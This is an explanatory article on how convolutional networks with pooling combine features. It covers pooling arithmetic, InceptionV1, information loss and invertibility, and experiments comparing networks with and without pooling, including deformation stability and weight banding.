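# How features combine in convolutional networks with pooling, and how researchers study it

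## Convolution, pooling and what it means for features to interact

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, that passes a picture through a series of layers and predicts what it shows. Parts of the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, parts of later ones to curves and textures, and parts of the last ones to dog heads or cars. Training produces these responses without a programmer specifying them. It adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's predictions match the labels on a large collection of example images. Most of the classic networks also contain pooling layers, which merge neighbouring responses and so shrink the data passed to the next layer.

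Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained networks. They want to know how later responses arise from earlier ones, such as which edges contribute to a curve detector or which parts contribute to a car detector. Pooling makes this harder to trace because it discards the exact positions of the responses it merges, and deeper layers receive only the merged version.

### From pixels to feature maps

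A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers, or as three grids, called channels, if the image is a colour photograph (one each for red, green and blue). The basic operation on these grids is convolution. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes it step by step. A kernel, a small grid of weights (3 by 3, say), slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products to produce one entry in an output grid. A 3-by-3 kernel fits in nine positions on a 5-by-5 input, so the output is 3 by 3. Designers can keep the original size by adding a border of zeros around the input. The weights are the same at every position, so a kernel that gives a high total on a vertical edge in one corner gives the same total on the same edge anywhere else.

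The layer then replaces every negative total with zero. This function, max(x, 0), is called ReLU. Without a nonlinear function like it between layers, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

The resulting grid is a feature map. A layer has many kernels, and each produces its own map, which is one channel of the layer's output. A unit, or neuron, is one channel. It computes the same function at every position of the image, and its activation at a position is the map's value there. A feature is the property of the image that a unit responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle. Some features correspond to a mixture of several units rather than a single one.

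After the first layer the input has dozens or hundreds of channels in place of three. The kernel then needs a separate slice of weights for each of them, and the layer sums the results. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, write the activation of output channel *o* at position (*i*, *j*) as

$$c_{i,j,o} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{h}\sum_{w}\sum_{u=1}^{N} \theta_{h,w,u,o}\, f_{\,r i+h,\; r j+w,\; u}\Big)$$

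where *f* is the input, *h* and *w* run over the cells of the kernel, *u* runs over the *N* input channels, *r* is the step size of the kernel, θ holds the weights and σ is ReLU. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, before the ReLU.

Four indices identify any weight between two layers. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) lists them as relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. The positions are relative because a weight belongs to an offset, such as "one step up and one step left", rather than to a fixed place in the image. Fixing both channels leaves a small grid of weights that shows where the input feature has to occur, relative to the unit's own position, to raise or lower the unit's activation. A layer that turns two maps into three with 3-by-3 kernels has six of these grids and 54 weights in all.

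### Pooling, stride and receptive field

A pooling layer also slides a window over its input, but it has no weights to learn. It replaces the contents of the window by one number. Springenberg and colleagues cover the usual choices with a single formula, the p-norm:

$$s_{i,j,u} = \Big(\sum_{h}\sum_{w} \big|f_{\,r i+h,\; r j+w,\; u}\big|^{p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

For a window that contains 3, 4, 0 and 0, the formula with p = 1 adds the entries and gives 7. Average pooling also divides by four, which gives 1.75. With p = 2, the formula is the L2 norm and gives 5. As p grows, the result approaches the largest entry. It is about 4.02 at p = 10, and in the limit of infinite p it is 4, which is max pooling, the most common kind.

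Convolution combines different features by summing over the input channels *u*. Pooling has no such sum and treats each channel separately, so a map of edges and a map of colours come out smaller but unmixed. Pooling also limits how precisely later convolutions can take the features' positions into account.

The stride is the step between neighbouring windows. A window of width *k* fits ⌊(*i* − *k*)/*s*⌋ + 1 times into a map of width *i* at stride *s*, so 2-by-2 pooling with stride 2 halves the width and height of a map whose sides are even. Convolutions can have strides too, so a network can shrink its maps without a pooling layer. Moving a kernel in steps of two gives the same result as moving it in steps of one and discarding every second output.

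The largest possible pooling window is the whole feature map. In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) proposed global average pooling, which averages each map over all positions and leaves one number per channel. Their last layer had one map for each category, and the map's average served directly as the evidence for that category. They wrote that the operation "sums out the spatial information", which they considered an advantage because it makes the classifier more robust to shifts of the object.

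The receptive field of an activation is the part of the image that can affect it. For a simple chain of layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width from the kernel widths *k* and the strides *s*:

$$r_0 = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big)+1$$

Each layer widens the receptive field by its kernel width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. Three 3-by-3 convolutions with stride 1 have a receptive field 7 pixels wide. If a 2-by-2 pooling layer with stride 2 follows the first of them, the width rises to 12, because neighbouring inputs to the later kernels are now two pixels apart. The formula gives an outer limit, and pixels near the centre influence the activation more than pixels at the edge because they have more paths to it.

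### Why designers pool

Pooling was originally motivated by tolerance to small shifts. In an example from the *Pooling* section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a 4-by-4 feature map contains one response of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and a 2-by-2 max-pooling layer with stride 2 divides it into four blocks. When the response moves from the first column to the second, it stays within its block and the output does not change. When it moves to the third column, it enters the next block, and the output response moves to the next cell. Local pooling therefore absorbs only some one-pixel shifts, which is weaker than invariance, where the response stays the same wherever the object goes. Average pooling behaves the same way here, except that its output is 0.25 instead of 1, because it depends on how much of the block the feature fills and not just on whether the feature occurs there.

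Pooling also widens receptive fields, as the arithmetic above shows. Springenberg and colleagues suspected that this benefit was crucial and that tolerance to shifts mattered less. They also suggested that pooling each channel separately might make training easier. Halving a map's width and height also cuts the computation for a convolution of a given size to a quarter, because the map has a quarter as many positions. Many newer networks shrink their maps with stride-2 convolutions instead and keep only a global average pooling layer at the end.

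### InceptionV1

Much of the evidence on how features combine comes from one image classifier. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network, which won the classification task in that year's ImageNet challenge under the team name GoogLeNet. The task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers call the network InceptionV1 in later interpretability work, such as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, and label its main building blocks mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on.

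Each of the nine blocks, or modules, runs four branches side by side on the same input: a 1-by-1 convolution, a 3-by-3 convolution, a 5-by-5 convolution, and a max-pooling step followed by a 1-by-1 convolution. The module then stacks the maps from all four. A 1-by-1 convolution covers a single position, so it only mixes channels. Another one comes before each larger kernel to reduce the number of channels and therefore the amount of computation.

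| Stage | Size of each map | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| 7 × 7 convolution, stride 2 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Max pooling, stride 2 | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 convolutions | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| Max pooling, stride 2 | 28 × 28 | 192 |
| mixed3a and mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 256, then 480 |
| Max pooling, stride 2 | 14 × 14 | 480 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 512, rising to 832 |
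| Max pooling, stride 2 | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5a and mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 832, then 1,024 |
| Global average pooling | 1 × 1 | 1,024 |

A final linear layer turns the 1,024 averages into scores for the 1,000 categories. The network halves the image's width and height five times, from 224 to 7, using a strided convolution the first time and max pooling the other four. One step on the last map therefore corresponds to 32 pixels in the photograph.

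Pooling reduces the computation needed in later layers. The last max-pooling layer sits between the modules mixed4e and mixed5a, whose matching branches have the same number of kernels. Szegedy and colleagues put mixed4e at 170 million operations and mixed5a at 54 million, although mixed5a receives more channels (832 against 528).

Receptive fields soon become larger than the image. Along the widest path through the network, the formula of Araujo, Norris and Sim gives a receptive field 27 pixels wide at the entrance to mixed3a, 91 after mixed3b and 299 after mixed4c. An activation near the middle of a mixed4c map can depend on every pixel of the photograph, and its position on the map only roughly indicates which pixels affected it.

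### Windows above wheels

One unit in mixed4c responds to cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Zoom In* that earlier window features excite it from the top of its kernel and earlier wheel features from the bottom. The kernel's weights for a window channel are large and positive in the upper rows, while those for a wheel channel are large and positive in the lower rows. A negative weight would mean that the earlier feature inhibits the later one. Mechanically, combining early features means only that the unit adds up the evidence for windows above and wheels below at each position, and the ReLU sets negative totals to zero. "Above" is coarse at this depth, though, because the maps that feed mixed4c have already gone through three rounds of max pooling and their cells are 16 pixels apart.

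The word "interact" has two senses. In the broad sense, earlier features interact when they jointly determine a later one, as the windows and wheels do for the car unit. In the narrower statistical sense, which Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) use in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, a set of variables interacts only if their joint influence is not additive. For two features *a* and *b*, this means that the output does not equal *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*) for any functions *g* and *h*. For a larger set, it means that the output does not equal any sum of terms that each leave out at least one member of the set. In the paper's example, *x*₁*x*₂ + sin(*x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄), *x*₁ and *x*₂ interact, as do *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄, but *x*₁ and *x*₃ do not.

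Features can jointly determine a unit's activation without interacting in the statistical sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a window and a wheel each add 1 to the car unit's total when they are in the right place, and that the bias is −1.5. Either part alone gives −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, while both together give 0.5. The joint effect is more than the sum of the separate effects, so the features interact statistically. If the bias is 0 instead, either part alone gives 1 and both together give 2. Both parts still determine the activation, but their effects add up, so there is no statistical interaction.

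The ReLU causes the non-additive effect in this example. Tsang and colleagues make the more general point that interactions arise at units with a nonlinear activation function, and that input features can interact only if their paths meet at a common unit before the output. Their analysis mainly concerns fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the layer below, but the reasoning about nonlinearity also applies to convolutional networks, including to max pooling. The maximum of two neighbouring responses of 1 is 1, not 2, so max pooling creates a statistical interaction between copies of the same feature at neighbouring positions. Average pooling creates no interactions because it is linear.

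A test for non-additive effects will miss a unit that only sums its input features. A list of large weights will include that unit, but it won't show whether the ReLU makes the features' combined effect non-additive.

### Looking at a unit

Researchers can look directly at the weights in the first layer. Each first-layer unit of InceptionV1 has 7 × 7 × 3 weights, and because the three input channels are red, green and blue, the weights form a small colour picture of roughly the pattern that excites the unit most. This method fails in the next 3-by-3 layer, where each unit has 3 × 3 × 64 weights, because 64 channels are far too many to display as colours. The 64 inputs are also not colours, so a large weight on one of them means little until someone has found out what that input responds to. Researchers can partly get around this with expanded weights, which they approximate by multiplying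 through the layers in between.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) noted in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that researchers had mostly visualised only the first layer, because they had no way to map deeper features back to pixels. Pictures of deeper units have therefore usually started from activations, and they come in three forms. The first is a heat map of the unit's feature map for one photograph, which shows where the unit responds. The second, used by Zeiler and Fergus, is a projection of a chosen activation back through the layers to the pixels, which shows what pattern in the photograph caused it. The third, used by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) in *Feature Visualization*, is an image that strongly activates the unit. Researchers can pick such images from a dataset or synthesise them by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the activation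 is high.

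## What pooling discards, in mathematical terms

Pooling is many-to-one, meaning that different feature maps can produce the same pooled map. For example, taking the maximum of each non-overlapping pair of neighbours turns both of the one-dimensional maps (3, 1, 0, 2) and (1, 3, 2, 0) into (3, 2). This discards the distance between the two strong responses, 3 and 2, which are three steps apart in the first map and adjacent in the second. A later unit that receives only the pooled values must give the same output for both maps, whatever its weights. Before pooling, a unit could distinguish them by adding the two middle values, which sum to 1 in the first map and 5 in the second.

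Average pooling gives (2, 1) for both maps, and L2 pooling gives (√10, 2) for both. The maps differ only by a swap inside each pair, and none of these operations depends on the order of the entries in a window.

Pooling therefore has no exact inverse. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) points to a weaker substitute, a right inverse, which returns some map that would pool to the given values. One right inverse for both maximum and average pooling fills each window with its pooled value. It turns (3, 2) into (3, 3, 2, 2), which pools to the same values but matches neither original. Researchers fill in missing positions in much the same way when they stretch a small map to the size of a photograph to show it as a heat map.

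### Maximum and sampling

Max pooling is dilation followed by sampling, as Sridhar and Breuß (2023) describe it in *Morphological Sampling Theorem and its Extension to Grey-value Images*. Dilation replaces each value with the maximum of the window around it, and sampling keeps only some of the results. *Lattice theory and algebraic models for deep convolutional learning* (2026) also separates max pooling with stride 1 from the usual strided version.

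Dilation and sampling discard different information. Dilation takes the maximum of each adjacent pair at stride 1, which turns (3, 1, 0, 2) into (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2, 0) into (3, 3, 2). These maps still differ, and they become identical only when sampling drops the middle value. Dilation alone merges other maps, such as (3, 1, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 1, 2), which both become (3, 1, 2). Strided convolutions sample in the same way, so a network without pooling layers can also lose information about position.

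How much information pooling discards depends on the feature map. Sridhar and Breuß extend an older theorem about black-and-white images to grey values. If an image has no bright or dark detail finer than the filter, its samples yield a lower and an upper reconstruction, and the original lies between them. Pooling therefore discards less from smooth maps than from maps with isolated peaks.

### Counting the loss

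Max pooling over 2-by-2 windows with stride 2 keeps one number out of four. *Fractional Max-Pooling* (Graham, 2014) describes this as discarding 75% of the data, with some invariance to shifts and distortions as a by-product. Part of the loss is the location of the maximum, which takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits to record because it could be in any of four cells. *SegNet* (2015) describes a network that labels every pixel and stores these locations, using two bits per window, so that later layers can put each maximum back in its place. Pooling also discards the other three values, leaving only the fact that none of them exceeded the maximum.

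After *n* halvings, one cell covers a block of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ positions. If pooling is the only operation, the cell keeps one value out of 4ⁿ and drops 2*n* bits of location. Three halvings give a block of 64 positions and a loss of 6 bits. Kelleher and Dobnik (2018) stress in *What is not where* that the loss grows with every pooling layer. They argue that image-captioning systems built on such networks capture which objects are in a picture but not where they are.

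Real networks have convolutions between the pooling layers, and these can respond to an arrangement of features while the map is still detailed enough to show it. Suppose a unit detects an edge immediately to the left of a corner. Pooling the unit's map blurs where this arrangement occurred, though the pooled map still shows that it occurred. But a unit in mixed4c can't respond to a fine arrangement that did not affect any earlier unit's pooled output.

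### What each kind keeps

The window 3, 4, 0, 0 from the p-norm example also shows what each kind of pooling keeps. The last column gives the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each entry.

| Pooling | Output | What the output keeps | Gradient for each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | The strongest response | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Average | 1.75 | The total, divided by four | 0.25 each |
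| L2 | 5 | The total of the squares, as a root | 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Global average, 7 × 7 map with zeros elsewhere | 0.14 | The total over the whole map, divided by 49 | About 0.02 each |

Each kind of pooling gives the same output for some windows that another kind distinguishes. Max pooling outputs 4 for both (4, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 4, 4), whose averages are 1 and 4. Average pooling outputs 1 for both (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), whose maxima are 4 and 1. L2 pooling distinguishes both of these pairs, but it gives the same output for (5, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 0, 0), which max pooling and average pooling both distinguish.

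Averaging does the most harm when features are rare. A single response of 1 on an otherwise zero 7-by-7 map has the same global average as a response of 1/49 at every position. *Detail-Preserving Pooling in Deep Networks* (2018) cites an analysis by Boureau and colleagues in which max pooling made categories easier to separate than average pooling did, particularly for features that are seldom active. *A Fully Trainable Network with RNN-based Pooling* (2017) notes that this analysis assumes a feature fires independently at each position. In real maps, neighbouring responses are rarely independent. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes a comparison in which average pooling did better than max pooling in a network with random weights.

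The gradients matter because training sends error signals backwards through them. For non-negative entries *f*ᵢ and a positive p-norm output *s*, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial f_i} = \left(\frac{f_i}{s}\right)^{p-1}$$

In p-norm pooling, p determines how the gradient is divided among the entries in a window. At p = 1, every entry receives the same gradient, as in average pooling, which also divides it by the window size. At p = 2, each entry receives a gradient proportional to its value. As p grows, the gradient concentrates on the largest entry. *Mad Max* (2018) describes this as a benefit of max pooling, because it pushes units to specialise. Average pooling also passes gradient to entries of zero, but if a ReLU produced the zero from a negative input, the gradient stops at the ReLU.

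A response can matter even when its gradient is zero. In the window (3, 2.9), the second entry has zero gradient under max pooling, but raising it by 0.2 lifts the output to 3.1, and deleting the 3 lowers the output only to 2.9. Which entry is largest also varies from image to image, so the effective weight between an early unit and a later one varies too.

### Overlapping windows and extra channels

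So far each example has had one map and windows that don't overlap. In *Geoffrey Hinton AMA*, a repost of his answers on Reddit, Hinton (2016) called pooling "a big mistake" because such windows lose the precise relationships between the parts of an object. He conceded that windows with enough overlap preserve positions accurately through "coarse coding", in which the combination of active windows indicates the position.

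InceptionV1 has some of this overlap because the max-pooling layers that halve its maps use 3-by-3 windows with stride 2. In one dimension, such windows cover positions 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. A lone response at position 3 activates two windows and one at position 4 activates only one, so away from the border the pooled map still gives the response's exact position. A stronger response nearby can make that position ambiguous. If position 2 has a response of 3, a response of 2 gives the same pooled values at position 3 as at position 4, because the window that contains both positions 2 and 3 keeps only the larger response.

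Extra channels can also help later units distinguish arrangements that pool to the same values. Suppose a second channel subtracts from each value of the original map its right-hand neighbour, using zero beyond the end and setting negative results to zero. For (3, 1, 0, 2) this channel is (2, 1, 0, 2), and for (1, 3, 2, 0) it is (0, 1, 2, 0). Max pooling this channel in pairs gives (2, 2) for the first and (1, 2) for the second. A later unit that receives both pooled channels can therefore tell the two arrangements apart, although each channel has lost its positions.

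### When the input can be recovered

Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations*, worked out how many pooled outputs are enough to determine the input. In their setting the input is a list of *N* numbers. The layer applies a set of filters to it, divides the filter responses into *K* separate pools and outputs the p-norm of each pool. If the filters consist of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the outputs determine the input with probability 1, up to its overall sign, under these conditions:

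- *K* ≥ 4*N* for max pooling and for p = 1 (the sum of absolute values);
- *K* ≥ 2*N* − 1 for L2 pooling.

The sign stays open because the p-norm takes absolute values, so an input and its negative give the same outputs.

The argument for max pooling compares the switches, the positions of the maxima within the pools. Suppose that two inputs give the same *K* outputs. If their switches agree in at least 2*N* − 1 pools, the same filters give the maxima there, and their responses to the two inputs are equal up to sign. At least *N* of those responses then have the same sign for both inputs, or at least *N* have opposite signs. Since *N* random filters determine an input completely, the inputs must be equal or each other's negatives. If the switches agree in fewer pools, they differ in at least 2*N* + 1, where the outputs come from unrelated random filters and match with probability zero. The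 proof doesn't require the switches to be known, whereas some methods record them to project activations back to pixels.

Recovery also has to be stable. Bruna and colleagues measure stability by a constant *A* such that two inputs a distance *d* apart always have outputs at least *A* × *d* apart. If *A* is 0.01, inputs at distance 1 may differ by only 0.01 after pooling, and a small error can hide the difference. In their random layers, the number of filters in a pool affects *A* but not whether the layer is invertible.

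InceptionV1 falls well short of the required ratios. It takes in a photograph as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The four max-pooling layers between its stages output 200,704, then 150,528, 94,080 and 40,768 numbers, and global average pooling leaves 1,024. A continuous function cannot turn *N* freely varying numbers into fewer than *N* without giving some different inputs the same output. InceptionV1's layers are continuous functions, so this must happen from the third of these pooling layers onwards.

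Recovery is much easier in practice, though, because photographs do not vary freely. Bruna and colleagues tried to reconstruct 16-by-16 image patches (*N* = 256) from pools of two filters each. Their algorithm started from a guess based on the ten training patches with the most similar pooled values, then repeatedly adjusted it to fit the outputs. With 330 pools, about 1.3 per input number, the squared cosine between original and reconstruction averaged 0.97, where 1 is perfect up to scale and sign. A standard algorithm without training patches reached 0.39. Maximum, L2 and p = 1 pooling were about equally hard to invert, although a different algorithm might change that result. The researchers acknowledge that their theorems barely use the distribution of the data, which clearly mattered in the experiments.

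Later theorems come closer to global pooling. *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) and *Injectivity, stability, and positive definiteness of max filtering* (2022) study an operation that compares a signal with all transformed copies of a template and keeps the best match. For circular shifts, where values that leave one end return at the other, the operation slides the template along the signal and takes the global maximum. For almost any choice of 2*d* templates, the maxima determine a signal of *d* numbers up to a shift, so only its absolute position is lost. Eight such templates would distinguish (3, 1, 0, 2) from (1, 3, 2, 0), since neither is a circular shift of the other. But these templates are as long as the signal, whereas InceptionV1's kernels are at most 7 cells wide.

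Averages can preserve a set of values without their order. If one channel holds *a* and *b* at two positions and another holds *a*² and *b*², the two averages determine which two values occurred, but not which came first. When each position holds a vector of *D* numbers, the averages preserve position only if the vectors encode it, and determining which vectors occurred takes more channels. *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) proves that one construction of this kind needs at least *D* + 1 weighted combinations of the vector's entries when *D* is 2 or more.

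Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, bound the reconstruction error for a random convolutional layer with max pooling. They assume that the input is a combination of a few filters, with at most one active position per filter. The bound is loose, allowing an error of about 61% of the input's length when the filters distort the squared lengths of the relevant sparse signals by up to 10%. Their reconstruction also needs more than the pooled values, because it uses switches to put the maxima back in place.

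### Absent, or present but hard to read

Information is absent from a layer when inputs that differ in it give exactly the same output, as the paired maps do. No method can recover it from that layer. If the outputs differ, the information is present, but it is hard to read when only a complicated or very precise function of many channels reveals the difference. Researchers often test for information by training a second model, called a decoder, to reconstruct the input from the layer's output. If the decoder succeeds, the information is present, but a failure doesn't show that it is absent, because the decoder may have been too weak.

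In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) applied this test to convolutions in nine image classifiers, including GoogLeNet. For each layer, they sampled the patches that its kernels cover and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output at that position. The score is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers. In seven of the networks, the first layer scored close to 1.0, while the last layer with a kernel larger than 1 by 1 scored 0.1 to 0.4. There was no pooling between patch and output, so convolution, normalisation and the activation function account for this loss. The best predictor of a layer's score was the number of independent directions in which its patches vary, relative to its number of output channels. Wider decoders recovered more wherever the layer was a real bottleneck,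 so the low scores are lower limits on what the outputs retain, and the linear decoder missed some variance that was still there.

ReLU can also discard information. Bruna and colleagues show that a ReLU layer with zero thresholds needs at least 2*N* filters to give every input of *N* numbers a different output. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a single layer does this, but leaves stacks of layers as an open problem.

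A network can also change how it encodes position. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017) distinguishes place-coded position, which depends on which unit is active, from rate-coded position, which depends on the output values. A heat map shows place-coded position directly. Global average pooling removes the map, but the channel averages can still encode position in their values.

In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed small photographs in the cells of a black grid and trained a network to identify the cell from its channel averages alone. The network was right every time on grids up to 7 by 7. When they shuffled the channels after pooling, accuracy on the 7-by-7 grid fell to about 21%, so the network's predictions depended on which channel held which value. Because this network had been trained to report location, they also tested a frozen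 ResNet-18 classifier trained on ImageNet. A simple readout could decode the location from its channel averages too. These tests concern only the absolute position of one object, not the arrangement of its parts.

Islam and colleagues then tested whether a model that labels every pixel of street scenes uses such channels. They ranked its 2,048 channels by how much mirroring the image changed each channel's average. Setting the top 500 to zero lowered the score for overlap with the correct labels from 74.0% to 64.7%, while removing 500 random channels lowered it only to 70.5%. Mirroring also reverses the shapes in the image, which could affect the ranking, but rankings that compensated by mirroring the kernels gave a similar pattern.

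## What networks learn when pooling is changed or removed

The mathematics of pooling limits what a pooled map can contain, but finding out what networks learn within those limits takes experiments. Researchers train networks that differ only in their pooling, so a consistent difference between the trained networks must come from the pooling. Such a comparison can show, for instance, that pooling makes a certain pattern of weights appear, but not how a particular trained network uses that pattern to recognise a car.

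### Accuracy without pooling

Springenberg and colleagues made the comparison on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten categories. They started from three base networks, A, B and C. Network C, the largest, has two pairs of 3-by-3 convolutions, and 3-by-3 max pooling with stride 2 follows each pair. They then trained three variants of each base network:

- The strided variant has no max pooling. The convolution before each removed layer moves in steps of two instead.
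- The all-convolutional variant has a new convolution with stride 2 in place of each max-pooling layer.
- The control keeps max pooling and has an extra convolution before it, which gives it about as many weights as the all-convolutional variant.

| Error on CIFAR-10 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network with max pooling | 12.47% | 10.20% | 9.74% |
| Strided | 13.46% | 10.98% | 10.19% |
| Control with max pooling | 10.21% | 9.33% | 9.31% |
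| All-convolutional | 10.30% | 9.10% | 9.08% |

Replacing max pooling lowered network C's error rate from 9.74% to 9.08%. Most of that gain came from the extra layers, because the control, which also had them but kept max pooling, reached 9.31%. The remaining 0.23 points amount to 23 of the 10,000 test images, and for network A the control did slightly better. With one error rate per network, these differences are too small to show which design is better.

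The strided variants, which keep only the top-left response of each 2-by-2 block, did worse than their base networks every time, by 0.45 to 0.99 points. The all-convolutional variant learns how to combine neighbouring responses and can also mix channels. A single convolution with a ReLU cannot compute a maximum, so this variant must have reached the same accuracy through a somewhat different computation.

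All twelve networks still average each map over the whole image at the end. A much larger all-convolutional network also removed this averaging, using strided convolutions to shrink its maps to a single position. Springenberg and colleagues modelled it on a max-pooling network, and its error was 4.41%, against 4.47% for the original. Both networks were trained on heavily distorted copies of the training images.

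The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. An enlarged all-convolutional version of network B had an error of 41.2%, with about a sixth as many weights as AlexNet, the max-pooling network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. AlexNet's error was 40.7%. But the two networks also differ in depth and much else, and Springenberg and colleagues wrote that a proper test of max pooling at this scale would take too much computation.

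Later architectures support this result. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) modernised the standard network ResNet-50 one step at a time. In one step, they replaced its opening layers, a 7-by-7 convolution and a max-pooling layer, with a single 4-by-4 convolution with stride 4. ImageNet accuracy went from 79.4% to 79.5%, averaged over three training runs. This step changed the convolution as well as the pooling, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. The resulting ConvNeXt networks have no local pooling and reach up to 87.8% ImageNet accuracy.

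How much a network shrinks its feature maps, and at which layers, can matter far more than the operation that shrinks them. *Learning strides in convolutional neural networks* (2022) found that a poor choice of strides lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by more than 18% on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 categories. By contrast, *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (2022) reports that letting the windows of ConvNeXt's strided convolutions overlap raised its accuracy by only 0.1%.

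### Tolerance to deformation

Two equally accurate networks can respond differently to a distorted image. If pooling is what makes a network tolerant of small distortions, networks without it should be more sensitive to them. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018), using networks that differed only in the layers that halve the resolution of their feature maps. On CIFAR-10, they compared max pooling, average pooling, keeping only the top-left response in each window, and strided convolutions with and without a ReLU. On ImageNet, they compared only max pooling and strided convolutions. They trained each network five times from different random initial weights.

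To deform an ImageNet photograph, they placed a 5-by-5 grid of control points on it, moved each point by up to 10 pixels in each direction and smoothly stretched the image to fit. They then measured how much a layer's activations *r* changed when the deformation τ turned an image *x* into τ(*x*):

$$\frac{d_{\cos}\big(r(x),\, r(\tau(x))\big)}{\mathrm{median}\; d_{\cos}\big(r(x),\, r(y)\big)}$$

The distance *d* is one minus the cosine of the angle between two sets of activations, and the median is over pairs of unrelated images. A score of 0 means the deformation had no effect on the layer's activations, and a score of 1 means the activations for the deformed copy differ from the original's as much as those for an unrelated image typically do.

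Before training, the networks with pooling were less sensitive to deformation than those without it, consistent with the traditional argument for pooling. Training made them more sensitive, so pooling had given them more tolerance than the task required. The networks without pooling became tolerant during training, and all the networks ended up with a similar pattern of sensitivity across layers.

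Ruderman and colleagues attribute much of the learned tolerance to smooth kernels, in which neighbouring weights are similar. A smooth kernel acts roughly like a coarser kernel combined with a blur, which has an effect similar to average pooling. They measured roughness as the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. A constant kernel scores 0, a 3-by-3 edge detector with columns of 1, 0 and −1 scores 1, and a checkerboard of 1 and −1 scores about 2.7. The randomly initialised kernels scored about 1.87, and training made them smoother in every architecture.

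Two further experiments support this explanation. Networks that started with smoothed random kernels were less sensitive to deformation before any training. When the researchers built tasks in which each category consisted of distorted copies of one handwritten digit, stronger distortions led to smoother kernels.

However, this convergence depends on the task. When Ruderman and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, networks with different kinds of pooling ended up with clearly different patterns of sensitivity to deformation. Training on a structured task seems to override the initial effect of the pooling, which otherwise persists. The measurements also cover only average sensitivity to one family of deformations, at the beginning and end of training, so a specific deformation could still affect the networks differently.

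### Weight banding

Pooling visibly affects the weights of some trained networks. In the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, the weights form horizontal stripes, which *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) attributes to the pooling after that layer.

The stripes are hard to see in the raw numbers because the layer has so many input channels. *Visualizing Weights* recommends one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation, which reduces the channels to three numbers per position. A picture can then show these as amounts of red, green and blue. For one unit, let *W* be a matrix with a row for each kernel position *x* and a column for each input channel *c*. The factorisation approximates it by

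$$W_{x,c} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{3} A_{x,k}\,P_{k,c}, \qquad A_{x,k} \ge 0$$

Each row of *P* is a pattern of weights over the input channels, and *A* gives the amount of each pattern at each position. Ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation requires both matrices to be non-negative, so it could not reproduce negative weights. The one-sided version requires only one matrix to be non-negative, here *A*, so the entries of *A* can serve as brightnesses.

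Suppose a kernel has three rows, one column and four input channels, with weights (2, 2, 0, −2) in the top row, (1, 1, 2, 0) in the middle and (0, 0, 2, 1) at the bottom. Two patterns can rebuild it exactly: (1, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 2, 1). The top row is twice the first pattern, the middle row is the sum of both, and the bottom row is the second pattern. Given these patterns, three pairs of amounts, one pair per row, describe all twelve weights. A picture with the first pattern in red and the second in green would show red at the top, a mixture in the middle and green at the bottom. Real kernels have far more channels, so three patterns fit them only approximately.

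In a banded layer, the colours hardly change along a row of the kernel but differ sharply between rows. So the unit's total depends much more on how far above or below an earlier feature occurs than on how far to the left or right. Petrov and colleagues found bands in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. They found none in AlexNet, where a fully connected layer receives the final map with its positions intact. That layer's weights vary strongly with height in the image.

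To find what causes the bands, the researchers built a simplified network with six groups of convolutions and L2 pooling between the groups. Global average pooling at the end leaves 512 numbers, which a fully connected layer uses to compute 1,001 category scores. This network reliably develops bands in its last convolutional layer, and usually in the two layers before it.

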